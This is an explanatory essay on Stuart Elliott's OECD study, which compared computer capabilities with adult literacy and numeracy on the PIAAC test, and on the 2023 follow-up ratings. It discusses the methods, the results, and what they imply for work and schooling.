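# Stuart Elliott's OECD study Computers and the Future of Skill Demand

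## The question Elliott asked and the test he used, to 2016

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017) is a study by Stuart Elliott of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In 2016 Elliott asked 11 computer scientists whether existing computer techniques could answer the questions in the OECD's international test of adult literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The study is best known for its estimate that 62% of workers in OECD countries used these skills daily at a level that computers were close to matching, while only 13% used them daily at a higher level.

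According to the OECD's profile *Stuart W. Elliott*, Elliott earned a doctorate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then trained in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. Before joining the OECD, he worked at the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, where he led studies on educational tests, applications of information technology and the measurement of productivity.

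### From job requirements to test questions

Two years earlier, in *Anticipating a Luddite Revival* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2014), Elliott had compared what computers could do with the demands of work. He sampled articles published from 2003 to 2012 in AI Magazine and IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, and noted what the systems they described could do in language, reasoning, vision and movement. One system screened medical articles for a research review, and another fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment. He then compared these abilities with the requirements listed in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates how much of each ability an occupation requires. The ratings use a seven-point scale, with sample tasks to illustrate levels 2, 4 and 6. Elliott judged that the research systems performed at roughly level 4, and calculated that about 81% of US jobs require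 no more than that.

The comparison assumed that new techniques appear in research papers long before they spread through workplaces, often by several decades. Someone who reads the journals can therefore look some way ahead without predicting any invention. Elliott acknowledged that an occupation's listed requirements may leave out the common sense a receptionist uses to handle an unexpected request. He also acknowledged that engineers may redesign a task so that the machine needs none of the worker's abilities. The cotton gin, for example, removed seeds without copying the finger movements of the people who had picked them out by hand. He called the results "only suggestive" and wanted fuller reviews once or twice a decade.

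Another limitation of O*NET was that it describes jobs, while Elliott's argument had come to depend on what people could do. If computers took over work at level 4, workers would have to move to work at level 6, and he observed that many people find the level 6 tasks difficult too. He could not use O*NET to find out how many people could do them.

Meanwhile, other researchers were directly estimating which occupations computers could take over. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced the most widely cited estimate, that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. They had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used nine O*NET variables to extend the labels statistically to about 700. In 2016, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn reworked the method to assess individual jobs and estimated that an average of 9% were at high risk across 21 OECD countries.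 *Setting the stage*, the opening chapter of the OECD's 2023 follow-up to Elliott's study, attributes part of the difference to variation among jobs with the same occupational title.

A spread from 9% to 47% suggests that the estimates depend a good deal on what the raters assume. Révai, Staneva and Baret, also of the OECD, explain why. The AI researchers in the Frey and Osborne study worked from one-line task descriptions, which gave little idea of how hard each task was. They had to make a single judgement about an occupation that mixes tasks a computer can do with tasks it cannot. Judging a whole job well also requires knowledge of both AI and job design, and Révai and colleagues think no expert has both.

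An expert assessing a test question avoids most of this. The text, the chart and the required answer are all on the page, so a computer scientist can work out what processing the answer would take without having to judge how firms organise work. Large numbers of people have also taken the same test, which provides the data on human performance that O*NET lacked. The OECD can also ask experts to assess the same questions again some years later.

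Elliott's experts raised some of the drawbacks of giving machines tests written for people. Engineers can often train a system to pass a particular test even though it can't do slightly different tasks, a problem known as overfitting. Test writers also take for granted abilities that nearly all adults share. One numeracy question asks for a count of packaged bottles in a picture. Most adults find it easy, but the experts gave computers their lowest rating on it because the packaging hides many of the bottles from image-recognition software. Computers could easily do the counting itself, so a low score on this question is weak evidence about their numeracy.

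### The Survey of Adult Skills

Elliott used the Survey of Adult Skills, a test the OECD runs through its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). People aged 16 to 65 take it in a session of one to two hours, usually at home with a trained interviewer. The interviewer also asks about their background and about the reading, calculating and computer work they do in their jobs, so researchers can link workers' proficiency to how they use it. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took part in the first cycle, which ran from 2011 to 2018, according to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, another chapter of the follow-up.

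Literacy in PIAAC means understanding, evaluating and using written texts; PIAAC does not test writing. Numeracy means using and interpreting mathematical information in adult life. The third skill is formally called "problem solving in technology-rich environments". The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) defines it in *Program for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC)* as using digital tools and networks to find and evaluate information, communicate with others and perform practical tasks.

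The questions imitate everyday tasks. Elliott describes two of the literacy questions in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, a 2018 essay for Issues in Science and Technology. In one, the respondent reads a web page about making international telephone calls and says when a caller needs a particular code. In the other, the respondent reads search results for books on genetically modified foods, each with a short description, and picks the book whose author criticizes the arguments on both sides. Numeracy questions cover topics such as household budgets or statistics in the news. The easiest numeracy questions take a single step, such as counting, while the hardest require combining several kinds of mathematical information from a long or abstract presentation.

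None of these tasks is specific to one occupation, because the test writers aimed for tasks that occur in many. They also left out much of what workers need. *How Technology Changes Demands for Human Skills*, an OECD working paper that predates the first PIAAC results, named advanced communication as a skill that technology-rich workplaces require and noted that PIAAC would not test it.

The OECD scores questions and people on the same 500-point scale. A question's score reflects how many respondents get it right, and a person's score reflects how many questions they get right and how difficult those questions are. Someone with a given score has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question with the same score. For literacy and numeracy, the OECD divides the scale into six proficiency levels, from below Level 1 up to Level 5. The telephone question is at Level 3 and the book question is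 at Level 4.

According to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, an adult in the middle of Level 2 in literacy answers 92% of Level 1 questions, about two-thirds of Level 2 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions correctly. The test has 15 literacy questions at Level 2 and 23 at Level 3, so this adult would get about 10 of the Level 2 questions and about 6 of the Level 3 questions right.

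A level is a pattern of success rates that fall as the questions get harder, so people at Level 2 also answer some Level 3 questions correctly. Placing a computer on the scale means measuring its success rate at each level of difficulty and finding the adults with the closest pattern. The match may be rough, because the scale orders questions by how hard people find them. The computer's exact position matters a great deal because most adults have similar scores. The OECD's *Evolution of human skills versus AI capabilities* reports that over two-thirds of adults are at Level 2 or Level 3 in literacy.

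### The ratings of 2016

Elliott found his 11 computer scientists through recommendations from social scientists who studied the economic effects of AI or from other computer scientists. Their fields included natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), reasoning, commonsense knowledge, computer vision and machine learning. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* lists them: Jill Burstein, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus, Art Graesser, Jerry Hobbs, Rebecca Passonneau, Vasile Rus, Vijay Saraswat, Jim Spohrer, Mark Steedman and Moshe Vardi. A few social scientists, including the economist Frank Levy, also reviewed the questions, but the ratings are from the computer scientists.

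The experts received the materials in advance and then met for two days at the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science that also paid part of the project's costs. They first agreed on ground rules. Each expert then judged whether computers could answer each question, choosing Yes, Maybe or No, and afterwards the group discussed the judgements. Time was short, so when someone mentioned a particular technique, the group seldom did more than cite a relevant research article. The OECD later acknowledged that the experts had no chance to work towards a full consensus on what computers could do.

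The ground rules limited the experts to existing techniques, meaning those that researchers had already demonstrated, whether or not anyone had built a product with them. This follows the 2014 article's reasoning that what works in the laboratory now is a guide to what may reach offices over the following decades.

The other limit was on the work of adapting those techniques. Nobody had built a system for answering PIAAC questions, so some development would be necessary, and without a limit on it an optimistic expert could have answered Yes to nearly every question. The experts therefore allowed for about a year's work by several people, at a cost of no more than $1 million. Elliott's 2018 essay compares this to what a large company might spend to automate a set of reading tasks that its workers perform often. The follow-up kept the same budget and period. Under its instructions, adaptation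 could include training a system on relevant examples or coding in the vocabulary and chart types it would encounter.

The experts judged a hypothetical system that a team could have built in 2016 within those limits. No team built one, and no computer took the test. Elliott acknowledged this limitation, but argued that the panel's members were prominent in the field and knew the research on language systems well enough to gauge the state of the art.

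In the telephone question, one of Elliott's two literacy examples, the calling code also appears in the text of the web page, so a program that searches for the code gets close to the answer. The other example, the book question, contains no word that picks out the right book. A program would have to understand both the question and each description, and the experts thought such full understanding was still beyond the techniques of 2016.

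Elliott turned the ratings into a score for computers by averaging the experts' ratings on each question and then averaging across questions, a method that can be called the average measure. If six experts answer Yes, two Maybe and three No, and a Maybe counts as half a Yes, the question scores 7 out of 11, or 64%. The mean of these scores over all the questions at one level is the computer's expected performance at that level, which Elliott could compare with adults' performance.

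I would not read too much into the likeness of the two percentages.

An adult's 67% is the share of questions answered correctly, while the computer's 64% in this example reflects how the experts split on a single question, which any actual system would get either right or wrong. With 11 raters, one expert's change from No to Yes raises a question's score by nine percentage points. How Maybe is scored also matters, since by the OECD's later count about 40% of the literacy questions in 2016 drew three or more uncertain answers. The follow-up switched to a majority measure, which counts a question as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion say it is.

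Elliott tested how far the literacy result depended on such choices. He recalculated it without the questions on which an expert was unsure, then with only the questions on which the experts largely agreed, and then without the experts who held the most extreme views. For an upper bound, he counted a question as solvable if at least three of the 11 experts thought so, to allow for new techniques that only a few of them might know about. Davis, Forbus and Graesser also rated the questions for the computers they expected in 2026. Elliott considered ten years the furthest ahead that any research programme could realistically plan.

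## What the 2017 report found and concluded for education

### The level of computers in 2016

By the experts' average ratings, computers performed about as well in literacy as adults at Level 2. Elliott reported in his 2018 essay in Issues in Science and Technology that his checks for unsure, disputed and extreme ratings did not change this result. His two upper bounds, the three-expert rule and the projections for 2026, were both close to Level 3.

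According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the follow-up to Elliott's study, the 2016 results for numeracy and problem solving with computers also resembled the performance of Level 2 adults. But Level 2 is a better result in problem solving than in literacy or numeracy. When the OECD counts workers with solid skills in all three areas, it requires only Level 2 in problem solving but Level 3 in the other two.

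The experts disagreed widely about numeracy, so the average is far from what some of them thought. By the OECD's later count, of the numeracy questions on which they gave a definite answer, Ernest Davis thought computers could solve 19%, Art Graesser 21%, Jim Spohrer 91% and Jerry Hobbs 98%.

The packaged-bottles question shows another problem with assigning a computer a human proficiency level. An adult who can't count the bottles in a picture will almost certainly fail at percentages too, so a wrong answer is good evidence of weak numeracy. The difficulty for a computer was seeing the bottles through their packaging, which it wouldn't need to do in a warehouse that keeps its stock in a database. Some experts suggested identifying the capabilities each question requires and rating computers on each one separately, but the OECD points out that the experts would first have had to agree on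 a list of capabilities.

### From ratings to workers

To apply the test results to the workforce, Elliott compared the computers' level with the proficiency of each worker in the PIAAC sample and considered whether the worker used the skills daily at work. He found that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the skills daily with a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing, 13% used them daily with a higher proficiency, and 25% did not use them daily.

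Daily use is an easy condition to meet. In the OECD's later analysis of 39 countries and economies, a worker meets it for literacy by doing any one of several kinds of reading every day, such as reading memos or emails. The OECD found that 52% of workers read memos or emails daily, while only 8% read professional journals and 8% read books.

The split also classifies workers by their own proficiency, not by the difficulty of their tasks. An engineer at Level 4 who reads nothing harder than delivery instructions all day is counted in the 13%, even though a computer could probably read the instructions. The OECD similarly notes of its own figures that the reading and calculating that computers can do easily is common at work, even among people capable of much harder tasks. The 13% may therefore overstate how many workers were doing tasks that computers could not do.

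It is also unclear what level of proficiency Elliott counted as better than computers. If computers performed like Level 2 adults, workers at Level 3 should qualify, but there are far too many of them for the 13% figure. The OECD's later literacy figures make it possible to check this.

| Position of the line | Daily users at or below it | Daily users above it | Not daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
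| Top of Level 2 (OECD, literacy) | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Top of Level 3 (OECD, literacy) | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Elliott's split (all three skills) | 62% | 13% | 25% |

The countries and skills differ, so the rows should not match exactly, but only a cutoff at the top of Level 3 gives figures near Elliott's. His 62% must therefore include most Level 3 workers, even though computers had not yet matched them on the average measure. The phrase "close to reproducing" allows for this difference.

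Elliott had some grounds for drawing the line at Level 3, since both of his upper bounds were close to it. The OECD's later rescoring by the majority measure also puts the computers of 2016 above Level 2, at 55% of the literacy questions, compared with 41% for a Level 2 adult and 67% for a Level 3 adult. Level 3 is a reasonable choice for a study of the coming decades, but it somewhat overstates what computers could do in 2016.

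Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, soon blurred this distinction. In *Can computers perform workplace tasks better than people?*, he wrote that two-thirds of workers were using the skills at a level "on par with that of computers", much as he had in the foreword to the 2017 report. If "on par" means Level 2, the table suggests the share was closer to one-third, at least for literacy.

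### Literacy at work since the 1990s

Elliott also examined how the use of literacy at work had changed before these newer techniques reached workplaces. PIAAC had run only once, so he compared its results with those of the International Adult Literacy Survey (IALS), a similar test from the 1990s.

Workers at every level of proficiency had become more likely to use literacy at work. But in most OECD countries the share of the workforce with high proficiency had fallen, so people with low or moderate proficiency were doing most of the additional reading. In the United States, the share of adults at Levels 4 and 5 fell between 1994 and 2012 while the share at Level 2 grew. Elliott observed in Issues in Science and Technology that this shift was larger than in other developed countries. The OECD later called the average change in literacy marginal across the 19 countries and economies that took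 part in both surveys.

Elliott thought this contradicted a common reading of the economic evidence. Many economists use wages to measure skill, reasoning that employers pay more for workers who can do more. Because more people now have highly paid jobs, they conclude that more people work with high skills. The literacy scores show no such rise, and Elliott judged the conclusion wrong, "at least with respect to literacy skills".

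Employers may pay high wages for management, programming or specialist knowledge, none of which PIAAC tests, so skill in a broader sense may have risen while literacy did not. The comparison with IALS still shows that wages are a poor substitute for a literacy test.

The report also bears on the idea of a race between education and technology, popularized by the economists Jan Tinbergen, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in which new technology keeps raising the demand for skill and schooling has to keep up. In the United Kingdom, for example, services grew from 41% of employment in 1890 to 72% in 1998, while average schooling rose from 4.8 to 13.1 years. Elliott noted that the idea does not fit the 19th century, when factories replaced skilled craft workers with unskilled ones. His own comparison suggests that it also fits literacy poorly in recent decades, because work came to involve more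 reading but the workforce did not become better at it.

### The argument about schooling

The growth in reading at work had been greatest among workers with low and middling proficiency, whose literacy computers were coming close to matching. Elliott expected this growth to reverse. His argument about education can be set out in four steps:

1. Over the coming decades, employers will be under strong economic pressure to use computers for tasks that require literacy, numeracy and problem solving.
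2. Demand will therefore fall for workers who are no better at these skills than computers, and they are the vast majority.
3. No education system has brought the vast majority of adults above the level that computers are close to reproducing.
4. More education of the kind that countries now provide is therefore unlikely to put most workers ahead of computers in these skills.

Elliott inferred from this that most adults' job prospects would increasingly depend on skills that PIAAC does not measure. Governments could not tell which of those skills to teach until someone had also compared how well people and computers perform on them.

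The claim that no country has done it rests on differences between national results. In his 2018 essay, Elliott reports that 12% of adults in the United States score at Level 4 or 5 in literacy, compared with 22% in Finland and 23% in Japan. A better school system might therefore roughly double the American share. Adults with more education also tend to score higher. Among those with a degree that takes at least two years after secondary school, the share is 24% in the United States, 36% in Finland and 37% in Japan.

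If a country had schools as good as Japan's and gave every adult a degree, a little over a third of adults would reach Level 4, assuming the new graduates did as well as today's. That estimate is probably too high, because some of today's graduates were already better readers before they enrolled. Elliott accepts that education improves cognitive skills, and he thinks the United States could do better than it does. But he doubts that any known system could bring most of the workforce to that level within a few decades.

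However, this pessimistic conclusion about education depends heavily on the assumption that computers have reached Level 3 or soon will. If computers were at Level 2, half of American adults would already be ahead of them, and a moderate improvement in schooling would put most adults ahead. Elliott's opinion that employers would take decades to apply the techniques makes the Level 3 assumption easier to accept, because the techniques would presumably keep improving in the meantime.

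### Whether this time is different

In the 2018 essay, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott applied the same reasoning to an older dispute over whether AI will affect work differently from earlier technologies. The standard reassurance is that workers displaced from agriculture, or their children, found other work as its share of the workforce fell from about 80% two centuries ago to only a few per cent today. Elliott agreed that an economy can reorganise itself around whatever work is left for people, but only if people can learn to do it.

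Elliott's test for whether AI will differ from past technologies was whether most workers can acquire the skills that the remaining jobs require. If they can, AI will probably resemble those technologies. In literacy, a computer at Level 1 would threaten few people's jobs, since few adults read that badly, while a computer at Level 3 would threaten most people's.

Forecasts of new jobs often mention critical thinking, creativity and social skills. Elliott doubted that people could do much critical or creative thinking at work without enough literacy to answer the Level 4 question about books on genetically modified foods, which most adults cannot reliably do. He also thought that forecasters overrate people's social skills and underrate those of computers, because computers could already recognise faces and respond to simple requests, while many people are bad at calming an angry customer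 or conducting a delicate negotiation. Nobody had measured how many people were better than computers at social tasks, so he left open whether social skills would turn out like literacy at Level 1 or at Level 3.

This is a sound way to frame the question, and it is more demanding than pointing to something a talented person can do and a computer can't. But it assumes that workers compete with computers skill by skill. Most jobs combine skills, so a computer that reads as well as a receptionist can't necessarily run a reception desk.

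### From capability to jobs

Elliott acknowledged this limit. The study covered three skills, and he listed common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement and social interaction among those it left out. The omissions matter because few workers use literacy alone. Later OECD figures show that across the PIAAC countries, 36% of workers use literacy daily together with at least five other general skills, such as writing, organising or advising people, and fewer than 1% use it with none.

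Elliott made no forecast of job losses. He wrote that workers whom computers could match would become less valuable for many tasks, which would reduce employment in some cases and wages in others. He did not expect these effects soon, because firms often take a decade or more to adopt a new production technology widely, and sometimes never do. The economy of 2017 reflected computer techniques that were already several decades old, and he thought the full effect of newer ones would probably take several more decades.

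Elliott warned in his 2018 essay that even a decade or two of notice might be too little time for schools to prepare, because education changes slowly.

Critics of automation studies put more weight on the gap between what a machine can do and what an employer will pay for. *The Prospects for Skills and Employment in an Age of Digital Disruption* (Brown, Lloyd and Souto-Otero, 2018) reviewed the research for British policy makers and recommended caution. It discusses Elliott's study among those that link automation to lower employment, and points out that the study covers only three of the skills used at work. It also objects more generally that estimates of what machines could do often ignore the cost of replacing people and the jobs that automation creates. Elliott had conceded most of this in advance, so the objections weaken a headline about two-thirds of workers more than they weaken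 the report itself.

Research on machines already in use was inconclusive about how much employment would fall. Brown and colleagues compared two studies of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5%. Graetz and Michaels, who studied 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, found no significant effect on total hours worked, but some evidence of fewer hours for low-skilled and middle-skilled workers. Factory robots are very different from software that reads, but the studies show that the same kind of machine can be accompanied by quite different changes in employment.

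The economist David Autor challenges the conclusion about schooling more directly. He argues that by replacing people in routine tasks, computers make problem solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. In a 2014 paper that Brown and colleagues discuss, he expected technology to keep raising the demand for skilled labour, and concluded that investment in people's skills must be at the centre of any long-term strategy. The OECD's follow-up adds that cheaper production can increase demand for a firm's products and so for its workers, and that AI also creates jobs. In the United States, advertised jobs requiring AI skills rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to almost 150,000 in 2018.

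Autor and Elliott could both be right about the demand for skilled workers. They disagree about how many people can become skilled enough to benefit. Elliott has better evidence on that question, at least for literacy, because he can cite what the best school systems have achieved. Autor's argument is stronger for jobs that use abilities PIAAC doesn't measure, such as nursing or electrical work, where workers may benefit from a computer that reads better than they do.

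In *Rethinking the Race Between Education & Technology*, published alongside Elliott's essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2018), Phillip Brown and Ewart Keep question whether skills are the main problem. They describe a view they call job scarcity. On this view, firms decide how to use technology, and many use it to turn the knowledge of professionals and managers into software that less skilled people can operate. Good jobs then become scarce even for the well educated, and more schooling mainly increases competition for them. If employers behave this way, getting more adults to Level 4 would not be enough to secure them jobs that use skills at that level.

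## The second round of ratings, 2021 to 2023

The OECD repeated the exercise five years later, and Elliott again led the project. In late 2021, 11 computer scientists judged which of PIAAC's 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions computers could answer. Six of them had served on the 2016 panel: Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus, Art Graesser, Jerry Hobbs, Vasile Rus and Jim Spohrer. The new members were Chandra Bhagavatula, Anthony Cohn, Yvette Graham, José Hernández-Orallo and Michael Witbrock. Because the 11 disagreed sharply about numeracy, the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning by computers, who rated the numeracy questions in September 2022.

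Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text, had already transformed research on language by 2021. According to *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the last chapter of the OECD's follow-up, the experts often had one of these models in mind, OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the literacy ratings and three months after the last numeracy ratings. By the time the OECD published the results in 2023, many readers had used a chatbot built on a newer model than GPT-3.

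### Changes to the procedure

The experts completed an online survey over two weeks, instead of meeting for two days as in 2016, and could consult one another by email during the survey. Ten days later they met online for four hours to discuss the questions they had disagreed on most. Each had a handout comparing their own ratings with the group's averages. The OECD was adapting the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, see how the group rated, and then rate again until they agree. All 11 experts could change their ratings after the discussion, but none did.

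A five-point scale replaced Yes, Maybe and No. Experts chose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, or answered "Don't know". The percentages express confidence, so 75% means that computers can probably answer the question, not that they would get it right three times out of four. The OECD also asked the experts to explain their ratings in writing and, if computers could not do all of a task, to say which parts they could do. It left out the test of problem solving with computers. It told the experts to imagine one system taking the whole literacy test and another taking the whole numeracy test, an instruction that caused a good deal of trouble.

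The OECD also scored the ratings differently. Its majority measure counts 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and ignores the other answers. If more than half of the remaining experts say Yes, the question counts as solvable. The measure leaves out questions with a tied vote. The computer's score is the share of the remaining questions that count as solvable. The OECD rescored the 2016 ratings the same way, so its figures for that year differ from those in the 2017 report.

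A majority score is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Suppose six experts think computers can answer a question and five think they can't. The computer scores 100% on that question by the majority measure and 55% (6 out of 11) by the average measure. If one expert switches from Yes to No, the majority score drops to zero, while the average score drops only to 45%.

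Such swings may partly cancel out on a long test, but PIAAC has only six numeracy questions at Level 4 or above, and the experts reached a majority on five of them. Computers scored 40% at that level, or two questions out of five. A single changed vote on a closely divided question would have changed the score to 20% or 60%.

### Literacy: from 55% to 80%

By the majority measure, computers could solve 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. None of the increase came from the easiest questions, at Level 1 or below, because the majority already considered all of them solvable in 2016. The table shows the OECD's results for the harder questions and the success rate of an average adult.

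| Literacy questions | All experts, 2016 | All experts, 2021 | Six returning experts, 2016 | Six returning experts, 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 63% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 33% | 76% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 22% | 78% | 20% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 48% | 85% | 50% |

In 2016, computers had almost the same profile as the average adult. Five years later they were well ahead at every level of difficulty, with an overall score between those of a Level 3 adult (67%) and a Level 4 adult (86%). The largest gain was on the hardest questions, but it is also the least certain, because the experts reached a majority on only ten of these questions and were more divided about them than about the easier ones.

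The OECD attributes the improvement to language models such as ELMo, GPT and BERT, all released in 2018. Developers train such a model once on a large body of text and then adapt it to particular tasks. This suited the ground rules of the exercise, which allowed a team a year and $1 million, because the team could start from a model that already handled language fairly well.

The gains varied by type of reading. Computers could solve 94% of the questions that involve finding information in a text, 71% of those that involve relating parts of a text to each other, and 44% of those that involve evaluating a text, for instance by judging its credibility. People also find the evaluation questions hard, with the average adult answering 37% of them correctly.

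Replacing five of the experts does not seem to explain the rise in literacy ratings. The five who left after 2016 had given middling to high ratings. Of their five replacements, two gave the lowest ratings in the new group, two gave the highest and one gave a middling rating. The six returning experts reported a larger rise than the full groups did, from 48% to 85%.

The statistical tests add little evidence that the ratings rose. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The OECD compared the experts' average ratings and obtained p-values of 0.08 for the full groups and 0.05 for the returning six, and called both increases significant. Both values match one-sided tests, which test only for an increase. Two-sided tests on the same data would give about 0.15 and 0.10. The test on the full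 groups also treats them as unrelated samples, although six people belonged to both.

There were too few raters for any statistical test to settle much. Five of the six returning experts raised their ratings, and language systems also improved on other tests over the same period, which is better evidence of a real improvement. Rus, the exception, told the group that he had imagined a more demanding kind of system, not that the technology had become worse.

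The meaning of the 80% figure is less clear. The OECD reports that some experts thought a system could answer many questions through "shallow" processing, by picking out the passage whose wording most resembled the question. Others assumed that a system able to take the whole test, and similar tests, would have to interpret the text, and they gave lower ratings.

One Level 2 question uses a short newspaper article with two bar charts that rank ten countries on financial indicators. The respondent has to name two countries whose values fall within a given range, and doesn't need to read the article. The experts agreed that computers still had difficulty reading charts. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar charts within the $1 million budget. The pessimists replied that no general system could yet answer arithmetic questions across charts, images and text,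 and that building one would take breakthroughs the budget could not fund.

Despite these disputes, the experts agreed that systems trained on enough similar material could answer most of the literacy questions one at a time, but that such systems would be useless for anything except PIAAC. They also agreed that no existing technology could handle the whole test as well as a highly proficient person. The 80% figure is therefore a better estimate of the share of questions computers could be trained to answer than of how well one system could read.

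### Numeracy: an apparent decline

The numeracy score fell from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in the second round, with drops of 19 percentage points on Level 3 questions and 35 points on the hardest ones. A real decline in ability is close to impossible, because the techniques researchers had published by 2016 were still available in 2021. The OECD calls the result "implausible".

Much of the disagreement was about what kind of system to imagine. PIAAC's numeracy questions use tables, maps, photographs and graphs, so a single system would need a wide range of abilities to answer them all. Some experts judged each question as a separate, narrow problem. Others considered whether one system could reason mathematically across the whole test and on similar questions outside it, and they generally gave lower ratings.

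The panel discussed a Level 2 question about a salesperson's logbook of work trips. The respondent calculates the travel expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles driven by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount. One group of experts said a team could train a question-answering system on similar tables, and rated the question high. The other group accepted that this might work for the logbook but doubted that anyone could build solutions for all the other questions and combine them in one system, so they rated it low.

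In 2016 Rus thought computers could solve 70% of the numeracy questions on which he gave a definite answer. In 2021 he put the figure at 2%, explaining that he now had a much more general system in mind. Most of the other returning experts gave higher figures in 2021 than in 2016.

| Expert | Numeracy, 2016 | Numeracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
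| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

The average of these six figures rises from 58% to 67%, or from 56% to 80% without Rus. By the majority measure, the six also saw improvement at every level of difficulty, including a rise from 20% to 60% on the hardest questions.

Much of the overall fall must therefore come from the change of panel. Vijay Saraswat and Jill Burstein, the two most optimistic numeracy raters of 2016, did not take part again, and four of the five most pessimistic raters in the second round were new. Some of the newcomers may have been pessimistic for the same reason as Rus, so the ratings alone aren't enough to separate the effect of new people from that of a new interpretation. The average measure also shows a fall, but a smaller one on the harder questions, so the scoring method increased the fall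 but did not cause it.

The OECD hoped clearer instructions would help. It gave the four specialists a fuller description of numeracy, nine sample questions and a larger imaginary budget, comparable to that of a major commercial AI project. It also asked them to describe the system they had in mind before they rated it. All four found the task clear, but one still rated nearly every question low, another rated most high, and two were in between.

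This time the four specialists disagreed about timing, and their ratings differed widely even though they had nearly the same view of the technology. Research on mathematical reasoning had moved quickly between the two numeracy rounds, with systems such as Google's Minerva, a language model adapted to quantitative problems. Three of the specialists thought computers could solve the test after a year of development, which the instructions allowed them to count. The fourth agreed that computers would probably solve it within a year, but rated the techniques as they stood.

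By the end, the 15 numeracy raters were far more divided than the literacy raters. On average, the majority on a numeracy question included 62% of the experts who gave a definite answer, compared with 78% in literacy. If the OECD had required a two-thirds majority, it could have used 48 of the 57 literacy questions but only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions.

The OECD concluded from the panel's discussion that computers' numeracy had probably changed little between 2016 and 2021, because researchers and companies had put less effort into such problems than into language. It also suggested that the experts of 2016 had known too little about the subject and had rated computers too generously. Both claims are plausible, though four of the six people who rated numeracy twice thought that computers had improved. The ratings do not show whether computers' numeracy improved or declined, or by how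 much.

### Two sets of forecasts for 2026

The experts also forecast how well computers would do in 2026. Davis, Forbus and Graesser had done this in 2016. By the majority measure, they expected computers to solve 91% of Level 3 literacy questions and 80% of the hardest ones. In numeracy they expected 86% at Level 3 but only 40% of the hardest questions.

The numeracy forecast reflects the forecasters' outlook as much as the technology. These three had been the panel's greatest sceptics on numeracy, and their forecast of 40% for 2026 was lower than the full panel's score for computers in 2016.

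The scoring method also affects the literacy forecast. Elliott had averaged the ratings in *Issues in Science and Technology* and described the same forecast as close to Level 3 performance. Under the majority measure, the forecast is that computers will answer 80% of Level 4 questions correctly, while a Level 3 adult answers fewer than 30% of them correctly.

In the second round, all 11 experts made forecasts, now only five years ahead. Researchers are used to that horizon because they often have to say in grant applications what they expect to achieve in three to five years. The majority expected computers to solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. The four specialists, who each gave a single forecast for the whole numeracy test, also expected 100%.

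A majority forecast of 100% means that more experts expected success than failure on each question, not that any of them were certain. Even so, the agreement on numeracy is striking, because the same experts disagreed about what computers could do at the time. An expert who thought in 2021 that a general system was still out of reach could expect one to exist five years later.

### What the headline figures count

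According to the OECD's summary of the results, AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57% to 88% in numeracy. The literacy figure comes from placing computers at about Level 3. On average across the OECD countries in PIAAC, 54% of adults score below Level 3 and 35% score at Level 3, so about 90% score at or below the computers' level.

In numeracy, the OECD could not settle on one level for computers because they resembled Level 2 adults on the easier questions and Level 3 adults on the harder ones. It therefore reported both that 57% of adults are at Level 2 or below and that 88% are at Level 3 or below. Placing computers at Level 3 overstates their ability, since Level 3 adults answer 74% of the whole test correctly and computers scored 66%. On the easiest questions, even Level 2 adults do better than computers, answering 89% correctly compared with 67%.

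"Outperform" here means doing better on PIAAC questions. The OECD warns that a computer with a Level 3 score may not handle everyday reading and calculation as flexibly as a person at Level 3. The experts described systems that would work only on PIAAC, which gives some support to this warning.

The OECD estimated that 59% of workers use literacy daily and are no more proficient at it than computers, with 27% at Level 3 and 32% below it. For numeracy, the share is 27% if computers are at Level 2 and 44% if they are at Level 3. AI could affect these workers' reading or calculating tasks, but the OECD does not predict that they will lose their jobs.

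The 59% is not directly comparable with the 62% in Elliott's 2017 report, so the lower figure doesn't show that computers became less capable. The 62% covers the use of all three PIAAC skills in OECD countries, while the 59% covers literacy alone and is an average across 39 countries and economies, some of them outside the OECD. The reports also used different measures to score computers, the average measure in 2017 and the majority measure in 2023.

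Even if both reports had used the same skills, countries and scoring, the percentage would have been a poor measure of progress. Both appear to count workers with proficiency up to the top of Level 3, although the experts placed computers at about that level only in the second round. Computers could therefore improve a lot between the two rounds without adding any workers to the count. If computers could solve the whole literacy test, as the panel expected by 2026, the figure could rise only from 59% to 70%, because the other 30% of workers do not use literacy every day.

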